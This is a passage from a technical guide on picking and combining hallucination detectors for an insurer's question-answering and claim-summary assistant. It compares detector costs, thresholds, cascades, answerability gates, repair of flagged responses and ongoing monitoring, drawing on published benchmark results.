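P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

Without those probabilities, the insurer can run the judge several times and count the verdicts, but it pays for every run.

Valentin and colleagues then combined several scores in a logistic regression, a simple model that learns a weight for each score from labelled examples. They tried every combination of scores whose total cost fit within a given budget and kept the one that worked best on validation data. With about ten scores, this search took 1.8 seconds.

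On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, SelfCheckGPT with ten extra answers had an F1 of 0.861, and a combination of scores limited to five language-model calls had an F1 of 0.862. Both had an accuracy of 80.1%. In another test, with Mixtral as the generator, adding the one-call True/False score to SelfCheckGPT gave about the same F1 with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine. On HaluEval's summaries, the best single score had an accuracy of 69.4%, and a combination of two had 70.8%. Adding more scores did not improve the results further.

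The savings on questions were much larger than the improvement on summaries. But the questions came without passages, so the test measured factuality instead of faithfulness, and the errors in HaluEval's summaries were added deliberately. The detector models are also from 2023. Valentin and colleagues say the method needs relatively little labelled data, but they used 80% of each dataset for calibration, or about 8,000 of HaluEval's 10,000 summaries. An insurer with 400 labels should combine two or three scores at most.

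They also counted every language-model call as one unit of cost. That no longer works when two models from the same company differ in price by a factor of ten.

### When a more expensive model pays for itself

Suppose the insurer could replace detector 1 with a more expensive detector 2. The formula for expected cost shows that the change pays for itself if

K₂ − K₁ < p(s₂ − s₁)M + (1 − p)(t₂ − t₁)F

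If the new model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, replacing A with it would save 28 cents per answer and 12 cents per summary, before subtracting the extra price of each check. The insurer should buy it for both tasks if the extra price is under 12 cents, and only for answers if the extra price is between 12 and 28 cents.

For a hosted judge, K depends on the number of tokens. OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens, and adds the three amounts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives the rates from July 2026 for two OpenAI models, and OpenAI's API price list gives the rates for the model chat-latest. The table assumes that the judge reads 1,500 tokens to check an answer, or 8,500 to check a summary of a long claim file, and writes 300 tokens in either case.

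| Model | Price per million tokens (input, output) | Check of an answer | Check of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20, $1.20 | $0.0007 | $0.0021 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2, $12 | $0.0066 | $0.0206 |
| chat-latest | $5, $30 | $0.0165 | $0.0515 |

Terra costs about 0.6 cents more than Luna per answer and 1.9 cents more per summary. To pay for itself on answers, it would have to catch one or two more of every 1,000 hallucinated answers than Luna does. On summaries, it would have to catch about four more of every 100 hallucinated ones, or wrongly flag two fewer of every 100 faithful ones. If errors cost a hundredth as much, as they might in an app that summarises film reviews, Terra would have to catch 15 more of every 100 hallucinated answers.

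Actual bills for checking are similarly low. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a total of $6.34 for a study in which a second judge gave 906 verdicts on individual claims, or about 0.7 cents per verdict. Running the paper's full pipeline once for one question cost 1.65 cents.

Two choices can raise K well above these figures. A judge that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would cost 3.9 cents per answer with Terra instead of 0.7. Splitting a summary into ten claims and checking each one separately means sending the claim file ten times. With chat-latest, ten copies of an 8,000-token file cost 40 cents. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million tokens for cached input (text it has recently processed), so caching would cut this to about 8 cents, excluding any storage fee.

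Prices also change quickly. According to Axios, OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20% on the same day. Terra went from costing about two and a half times as much as Luna to ten times as much. The insurer should rerun the calculation after a change like this, even if its detectors and documents are the same.

For a model on the insurer's own hardware, K is the hourly cost of the machine divided by the number of checks per hour. If the machine costs $2 an hour, each check costs 0.02 cents at 10,000 checks an hour but two cents at 100, which is about the same as checking a long summary with Terra. So a small model is not always cheaper for an insurer with little traffic.

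### Measured running times

Li and colleagues measured how long the detectors in OpenHalDet take to process 100 responses, including the time to produce any extra text they need. The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B on one Nvidia H800 graphics processor, with four datasets of science questions, conversations, mathematics and code. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Extra text per response | Seconds per 100 responses | AUROC |
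|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (average token uncertainty) | None | 4.5 | 0.773 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | None | 4.6 | 0.583 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 3 tokens | 10.9 | 0.577 |
| Self-evaluation (true or false) | 68 tokens | 173.9 | 0.748 |
| Entropy over repeated responses | 224 tokens | 435.3 | 0.815 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 224 tokens | 441.1 | 0.770 |

Running time depends mostly on how much text the model has to write. SelfCheckGPT took almost 100 times as long as perplexity and was no more accurate on these datasets. SAR also compares five extra responses, but its listed time of 5.1 seconds almost certainly excludes the time to generate them. In *HalluScan* (2026), the method with the highest AUROC also needs five runs of the language model.

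The timed datasets include no summaries or retrieval-augmented responses, but OpenHalDet's accuracy tests cover both. They suggest that the extra time is more likely to be worthwhile for summaries:

| Generator | Retrieved: perplexity | Retrieved: SelfCheckGPT | Summaries: perplexity | Summaries: SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.621 | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
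| Qwen3-8B | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.553 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.541 | 0.589 |

Averaged over the four generators, resampling raised AUROC by 0.05 on summaries and lowered it by 0.01 on retrieval-augmented responses. The evidence for summaries is weak, because more than half of the gain comes from Llama-3.2-3B. That model's result is based on 200 summaries, and the 95% intervals for the two detectors overlap slightly. With resampling, AUROC on summaries is still below 0.65 for three of the four generators, so the insurer would probably do better to spend the money on a judge that reads the claim file.

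Probes add very little delay if the generator's activations are already available. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-14B took 0.0126 seconds per trivia answer, compared with about 0.64 seconds to generate the answer. The researchers processed 256 answers at a time, so an answer processed alone could take longer.

The insurer can include delay in K by putting a price on each second a customer waits. At one cent a second, SelfCheckGPT's 4.4 seconds would add 4.4 cents to the cost of checking an answer, more than twice the price of the same check with chat-latest. For a claim summary that staff open the next morning, the delay costs nothing, so only the price of computing matters.

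## One detector, one for each task, or several in sequence

Claims staff can wait overnight for a summary to be checked, but a customer in a chat needs an answer quickly. The insurer could still use one detector for both tasks, with one threshold or two. It could also buy a detector for each task, or run a cheap detector before an expensive one. Some requests complicate the choice because they combine both tasks, such as "summarise what these policies say about flood damage".

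### One general detector

A single detector is the easiest to maintain because the insurer has only one model and one set of test results to keep up to date, and doesn't have to identify the task for each request. The 4-billion-parameter judge that Parchiev and colleagues trained on RAGTruth did well on both answers and summaries, so one model can be enough.

A single detector may still need different instructions for each task. *HalluClean* describes one framework that detects and corrects hallucinations in question answering, summarisation, dialogue and two other tasks, using short prompts to switch between them.

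Using one detector with the same threshold for both tasks fails when the same score means different things on each. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used a language model to estimate the probability that the source supports each claim in a response. They tested 916 RAGTruth responses, all of which another detector had flagged. The median probability was 0.971 for claims in summaries but 0.562 for claims in answers, and a single threshold of 0.5 rejected 34.3% of the summary claims and 49.6% of the answer claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues attribute this to the model being less confident about answers, and suggest a separate threshold for each task.

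### One detector with two thresholds

If one detector ranks responses well on both tasks, the obvious next step is to give each task its own threshold. This adds no running cost, and each threshold can reflect how often hallucinations occur in that task and how much harm a missed hallucination does.

A threshold can't improve the ranking, however. If a detector's AUROC on summaries is close to 0.5, a low threshold will flag nearly all of them and a high one will miss most of the errors. The insurer also needs enough labelled hallucinations from each task to choose the thresholds, and the application has to record which task each response came from.

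### A detector for each task

The best detector for answers may not be the best for summaries. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, found that the ranking of their detectors varied considerably across question-answering datasets, and recommend tailoring detectors to the application. Their detectors checked factuality without a source text, but the results for sentence-level and whole-response detectors on HalluMix also varied by dataset.

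Two detectors need two sets of tests, prompts and updates. If the insurer trains them separately, each also gets only part of the labelled data. With only 40 labelled hallucinations per task, the larger risk is that the second detector looks better by chance and the insurer maintains an extra system for no benefit.

### Requests that are both tasks

A request to summarise what several policies say about flood damage begins with retrieval, so the retrieved passages may not mention floods. The output may also be much longer than an ordinary answer, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

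Suppose the retriever finds a home policy that excludes floods and a caravan policy that covers them. The assistant writes, "The home policy covers flood damage." A detector that accepts support from any passage may pass this sentence because of the caravan policy. To catch the error, the detector needs each passage labelled with its policy's name. It also needs the user's request, as it does for any other answer.

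A general judge can take all of this in one prompt. With a detector for each task, the insurer has to send the response to one of them or to both. If it flags the response when either detector does, and each detector wrongly flags 20% of faithful responses, it would wrongly flag up to 40% of them, or 36% if the detectors' mistakes are independent.

A system with one detector and two thresholds can start mixed requests on the question-answering threshold if customers read the result, because a missed hallucination would do about as much harm there as in an answer. Mixed requests should get their own threshold once staff have labelled enough of them.

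If the retriever misses an exclusion, none of these arrangements can find it. The summary would be faithful to the retrieved passages and still mislead the customer.

### A cascade

A cascade runs a cheap detector, or gate, on every response and sends only the doubtful ones to a more expensive judge. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the general formula for its average price:

C = c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …

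Here c₁ is the price of the first detector, c₂ is the price of the second, and β₁ is the share of responses that the first one forwards. If the first detector costs 0.01 cents per response and forwards 40% of responses to a judge that costs 1 cent, the average cost per response is 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.41 cents.

If the gate forwards 95% of hallucinated responses and the judge catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all hallucinated responses. When the 90% comes from testing the judge on all kinds of responses, this calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, so that the judge does equally well on the responses the gate forwards.

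Out of 100 hallucinated responses, the judge alone would miss ten and the gate misses five. If the judge would also have missed those five, the cascade catches 90. If the judge would have caught all five, the cascade catches 85.

Correlation matters more for false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, a gate that forwards 40% of all responses and 95% of the hallucinated ones must forward about 34% of the faithful ones. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful responses:

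| | Judge alone | Cascade, independent mistakes | Cascade, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses caught | 90% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Faithful responses wrongly flagged | 10% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Average price | 1 cent | 0.41 cents | 0.41 cents |

In the last column, the judge would also have missed every hallucination the gate misses, and the gate forwards every faithful response the judge wrongly flags. The cascade therefore gives the same verdicts as the judge alone at 41% of the cost.

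Real models seem closer to the last column. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared jev with three language models that graded texts against written criteria. When jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Cascades that started with jev were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. But the language models cost at least 16 times as much as jev, so a cascade could still save a lot of money. The study didn't test hallucination detection.

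*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are individually accurate. Choosing a gate and a judge from different developers should therefore help a little, but it won't make their mistakes independent, since Rao and Callison-Burch's models already came from different companies.

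Shared mistakes do more damage when a system runs several detectors to catch extra errors. If the insurer ran both the gate and the judge on every response and flagged it when either did, they would catch 99.5% of hallucinations with independent mistakes but only 95% with shared ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation, those ten are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges.

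Combining detectors can make results worse. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier to combine four detectors, and its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.062 lower than the best single detector's. Bouchard and Chauhan instead used a weighted average tuned on graded answers, which usually beat its component detectors. An insurer that wants to combine detectors should check on held-out examples that the combination beats the best single detector.

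### When the saving is worth it

The cascade saves 0.59 cents per response. Using the costs and base rates from the expected-cost example, and assuming independent mistakes and 40% forwarded on each task, the full comparison with the judge alone is:

| Change per response | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misses | +18.0 cents | +2.3 cents |
| Fewer false alarms | −5.9 cents | −6.0 cents |
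| Cheaper checking | −0.6 cents | −0.6 cents |
| Total | +11.5 cents | −4.3 cents |

For answers, the cascade loses far more through missed hallucinations than it saves on checking. For summaries it gives a net gain, but nearly all of that comes from fewer false alarms. The insurer might get much of the same gain without adding a gate, by raising the judge's threshold on summaries. If the detectors make the same mistakes, the cascade saves only 0.6 cents on either task.

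A gate is more attractive when errors cost less. If misses and false alarms cost a hundredth as much, as in the film-review app, the savings on checking would exceed the cost of the extra misses on both tasks.

The gate's threshold should depend on how many missed hallucinations the insurer can tolerate. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) expresses this as a limit α on the share of hallucinated responses that a detector misses. One way to meet this limit is to score n responses known to be hallucinated, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position α(n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold. With 40 hallucinations and a 5% limit, that is the second-lowest score. With fewer than 19 hallucinations at the same limit, the position rounds down to zero and the gate has to forward every response.

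The limit holds on average over repeated samples, and only if future hallucinations resemble the labelled ones. It does not restrict how many faithful responses the gate forwards, so a weak gate can meet the limit and save almost no money.

### RAGScope

In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a gate that needs very little compute could work. Its simplest version removes common words such as "the" from a response and measures the share of the remaining content words that don't appear in the source. In the assistant's claim summary, two of the 11 content words, "insurer" and "approved", are missing from the file, so the score is 0.18. A harmless paraphrase could easily score higher, while an answer that drops "not" from a policy exclusion could score 0.

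The full version, RAGScope-E, adds other measures of overlap, including how many of the response's numbers appear in the source. A logistic regression combines the measures into a risk score without running a language model or an entailment model. The table compares RAGScope-E with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

| RAGTruth test responses | Answers | Summaries |
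|---|---|---|
| Share hallucinated | 17.8% | 22.7% |
| RAGScope-E: AUROC | 0.771 | 0.682 |
| ROUGE-L: AUROC | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| RAGScope-E: share hallucinated in the riskiest 10% | 46.7% | 45.6% |
| RAGScope-E: share hallucinated in the safest 50% | 6.7% | 13.6% |

RAGScope-E's AUROC was 0.663 on RAGTruth's business overviews. Its pooled score of 0.798 is higher than its score on any single task, so the insurer should ignore the pooled score.

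On these figures, if the gate in a cascade accepted the safest half of the responses and forwarded the rest, it would forward about 81% of the hallucinated answers and 70% of the hallucinated summaries. Both are well below the 95% in the worked example. With a judge that catches 90% of the hallucinations it receives, the cascade would catch about 73% of the hallucinated answers and 63% of the hallucinated summaries. The study tested the gate and some stronger detectors separately, not in sequence.

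RAGScope-E took 6.22 milliseconds per response on an ordinary processor, compared with 145.75 for a small DeBERTa entailment model and 223.07 for HHEM. It also had the highest pooled AUROC of the three, but the comparison favoured it. The entailment model received only three source sentences, HHEM's input was cut off at 512 tokens, and only RAGScope-E was fitted to the test data.

The gate was much less reliable on datasets it had not been trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a version with fewer features on HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 answers from six datasets. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, its AUROC was 0.879. When they held out one dataset at a time and trained on the other five, its average AUROC fell to 0.466.

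On RAGTruth, the gate's AUROC fell to 0.218, meaning that it gave the faithful answer a higher risk score than the hallucinated one in 78% of pairs. The count of missing words, which needs no training, still scored 0.702. The gate had probably learned links between format, overlap and labels that held in the other datasets but not in RAGTruth.

A small number of labels from the new dataset repaired most of the damage:

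| Labels from the new dataset | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, trained on other datasets | 0.466 |
| None, count of missing words | 0.644 |
| 25 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 0.665 |
| 100 | 0.675 |
| 200 | 0.685 |

With 50 labels, the trained gate was slightly better than the count of missing words, and another 150 labels added only 0.02. That is enough to avoid a reversed ranking, but 0.685 is weak for a gate. HaluBench contains no summaries, so the insurer can't assume the same number of labels would be enough for claim summaries.

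The word count performed close to chance on DROP and FinanceBench. Many answers in those datasets require a calculation, so a correct answer may contain a number that isn't in the source. An insurer whose customers often ask about days or totals should expect a similar problem.

### HalluScan's router

*HalluScan* uses a router that predicts how risky a response is and then chooses a detector, instead of running detectors in a fixed order as a cascade does. The experiment covers 600 responses from four small language models to general-knowledge and science questions, but no summaries.

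An entailment model reached an AUROC of 0.584 without any extra runs of the language model, and self-evaluation reached 0.688 with five. No other method matched either score with as few runs. Comparing repeated answers, for example, also took five runs but reached only 0.638.

The router would send 40% of responses to the entailment model and 60% to one of the five-run methods. This averages three runs per response, compared with five for always using self-evaluation. The router's reported AUROC of about 0.634 is an estimate, calculated by averaging the three detectors' scores, weighted by the share of responses each receives. By the same calculation, sending a random 40% of responses to the entailment model and the rest to self-evaluation would give 0.646, so the estimate provides no evidence that the router chooses well.

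Another version of the study reports a twofold saving with an AUROC loss of 0.1%. There, the entailment model is the best detector, at 0.88, and the router uses it only for risky responses. The two versions differ on which detector is worth the extra money, so neither saving is a sound basis for the insurer's budget.

### Checking before the answer is written

For questions, an answerability gate can check whether the retrieved passages contain an answer before the generator writes anything. If they don't, the system can search again or decline to answer.

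Parchiev and colleagues tested detectors for this on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage. DeBERTa-v3, a small model with earlier entailment training, reached an AUROC of 0.913. This matched GPT-5.4-mini and was not far behind their trained Qwen3-4B, which reached 0.957. ModernBERT scored 0.500, which is no better than chance. A small model can therefore work well, but the insurer has to test the one it plans to use.

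They then added two gates to SimpleMem, a system that stores facts from long conversations and retrieves them to answer later questions. One gate checked answerability before generation and the other checked faithfulness afterwards. GPT-5.4-mini was the judge for both, and a larger Qwen model wrote the answers.

| Gates | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy of answers given | Right answers given per 100 questions | Wrong answers given per 100 questions |
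|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.4% | 62.4 | 37.6 |
| Answerability | 21.2% | 72.5% | 57.1 | 21.7 |
| Faithfulness | 20.0% | 68.8% | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Both | 35.9% | 79.3% | 50.8 | 13.3 |

The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the trade-off behind the rise in accuracy. Out of 100 questions, the two gates together stopped about 24 wrong answers and 12 right ones. The answerability gate alone stopped 16 wrong answers and five right ones. Adding the faithfulness gate stopped another eight wrong answers and six right ones. The second gate is worthwhile for questions about insurance cover if a wrong answer is much worse than making the customer wait for a person.

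The gates also raised accuracy on answered questions in two other memory systems, from 37.8% to 51.0% with Mem0 and from 50.2% to 64.5% with LightMem. With the gates, 36–38% of questions went unanswered.

Parchiev and colleagues set the thresholds by ranking the test questions themselves and withholding roughly the riskiest fifth at each gate. A deployed system must set its thresholds before the questions arrive, so the insurer may see a smaller gain. The test questions were also about past conversations rather than policy documents.

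An ordinary summary has no direct equivalent of the answerability gate, because it only has to report what the claim file contains, and even a sparse file can be summarised briefly and faithfully. The insurer can check beforehand that the file is readable, complete and attached to the right claim, but these checks don't compare a question with a source. A mixed request needs the gate because the policies may contain nothing about floods. An instruction such as "summarise why we rejected this claim" also needs it when the decision is still pending.

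### What to do with a flagged response

The application can block a flagged response, regenerate it, repair it or send it to a person. Blocking is safest for customers, provided they get a clear message and a way to reach staff. It makes less sense for claim summaries, because staff can check a doubtful sentence against the file.

Retrying makes sense when an answer was based on incomplete passages, because the assistant can search for more of the policy and may find the page that supports the £250. A summary's source is already complete, so a second attempt can help only if the generator's mistake was partly random.

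Unlimited retries are dangerous because they give the generator more chances to produce an error that the detector misses. Suppose the generator gets a difficult question wrong 90% of the time, and the detector catches 85% of wrong answers and passes 80% of right ones. Without retries, the customer receives a wrong answer 13.5% of the time. This rises to 24% with one retry and 63% with unlimited retries. The insurer should allow one retry at most, and only after something has changed, such as the passages or the prompt.

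Automatic repair keeps more of the response. Mulakkayala and colleagues split the 916 flagged responses into claims and compared three ways of fixing those that the source did not seem to support. They could delete the claim, replace it with text from the source, or have a language model rewrite it. Deletion kept 64.3% of the text on average and rewriting kept 80.1%. The next table gives the share of responses that their main LLM judge considered hallucinated:

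| | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| After deletion | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| After rewriting | 53.0% | 47.5% |

Two other judges also ranked deletion first, but one still flagged 97.7% of all responses after rewriting. The judges agreed poorly with human labels, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. Nobody measured whether the repaired responses were still useful.

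The system's repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 flagged responses that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as faithful. Only about 40% of the claims the system judged unsupported overlapped with an error the annotators had marked.

In the insurer's claim summary, deletion would remove the £2,400 along with the false approval. A good rewrite would say that the adjuster estimated repairs at £2,400. Deletion is riskier in an answer about cover, because wrongly deleting the 30-day condition would leave the customer with only "Yes". Any repaired answer therefore needs another check as a whole.

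Human review is the most reliable option, but reviewers can check only a limited number of outputs. If they read the 10% of RAGTruth's answers that RAGScope-E ranks as riskiest, nearly half of those answers would be hallucinated, but reviewers would find only about 26% of all hallucinated answers. For summaries, they would find about 20% of the hallucinated ones.

### Choosing for the insurer

The insurer can start with one prompted large judge and add to it only when a measurement justifies the change.

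1. Log the task and count the mixed requests. Their share of traffic decides whether they need their own test sample. If they are rare, staff can review them all.

2. Run the judge on the labelled summaries and answers, with a separate instruction for each task. The expected cost per response decides whether to keep it. It should cost less than flagging nothing and less than sending everything to staff, on each task.

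3. Choose a threshold for each task on half of the labelled examples, then compare the costs on the other half. If two thresholds save no more than one, keep one.

4. Look for a second detector only if one task still costs too much. The deciding measurement is the difference in cost between the two detectors on the same responses from that task. The saving should be larger than chance would explain and should cover the work of maintaining another system.

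5. Read the hallucinated answers and count how many had passages that didn't contain the answer. If this is a large share, test an answerability gate and count the wrong answers it stops and the right ones it withholds. If most errors come from misread passages, the gate won't help much.

6. Consider a cascade if checking is too slow or expensive. Run the gate and the judge on every labelled response, and count the errors that the judge catches but the gate would not have forwarded. At $20 per missed answer, one such error cancels the saving on about 3,400 checks, before counting any change in false alarms. With the insurer's costs, this probably rules out a gate for answers.

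7. Decide what happens to flagged responses. For answers, the insurer can search once more and then pass the question to staff. For summaries, it can highlight the doubtful sentence for the claims handler. Before allowing automatic repairs, staff should compare a sample with the originals and count how many got worse.

The insurer would then probably use one judge with two instructions and two thresholds, plus an answerability gate for questions if retrieval often fails. A cascade could be reasonable for an application with far more traffic and less serious errors.

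The insurer should retest after switching to a new generator, judge, prompt or retriever, and when it adds a new type of policy or changes the layout of claim files. It can also monitor the flag rate to detect unannounced changes. A detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% should flag about 33% of answers at a base rate of 20%. In a week with 1,000 answers, a rate below 30% or above 36% would be unusual enough to investigate.

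The flag rate can also stay level while the detector gets worse, if extra false alarms offset extra misses. So each month, staff should read 100 randomly chosen answers that the detector passed. If the detector hasn't got worse, four or five of them should be hallucinated, and ten or more would turn up by chance less than 2% of the time. If staff find that many, the insurer should label a new sample and repeat the process from the second step.
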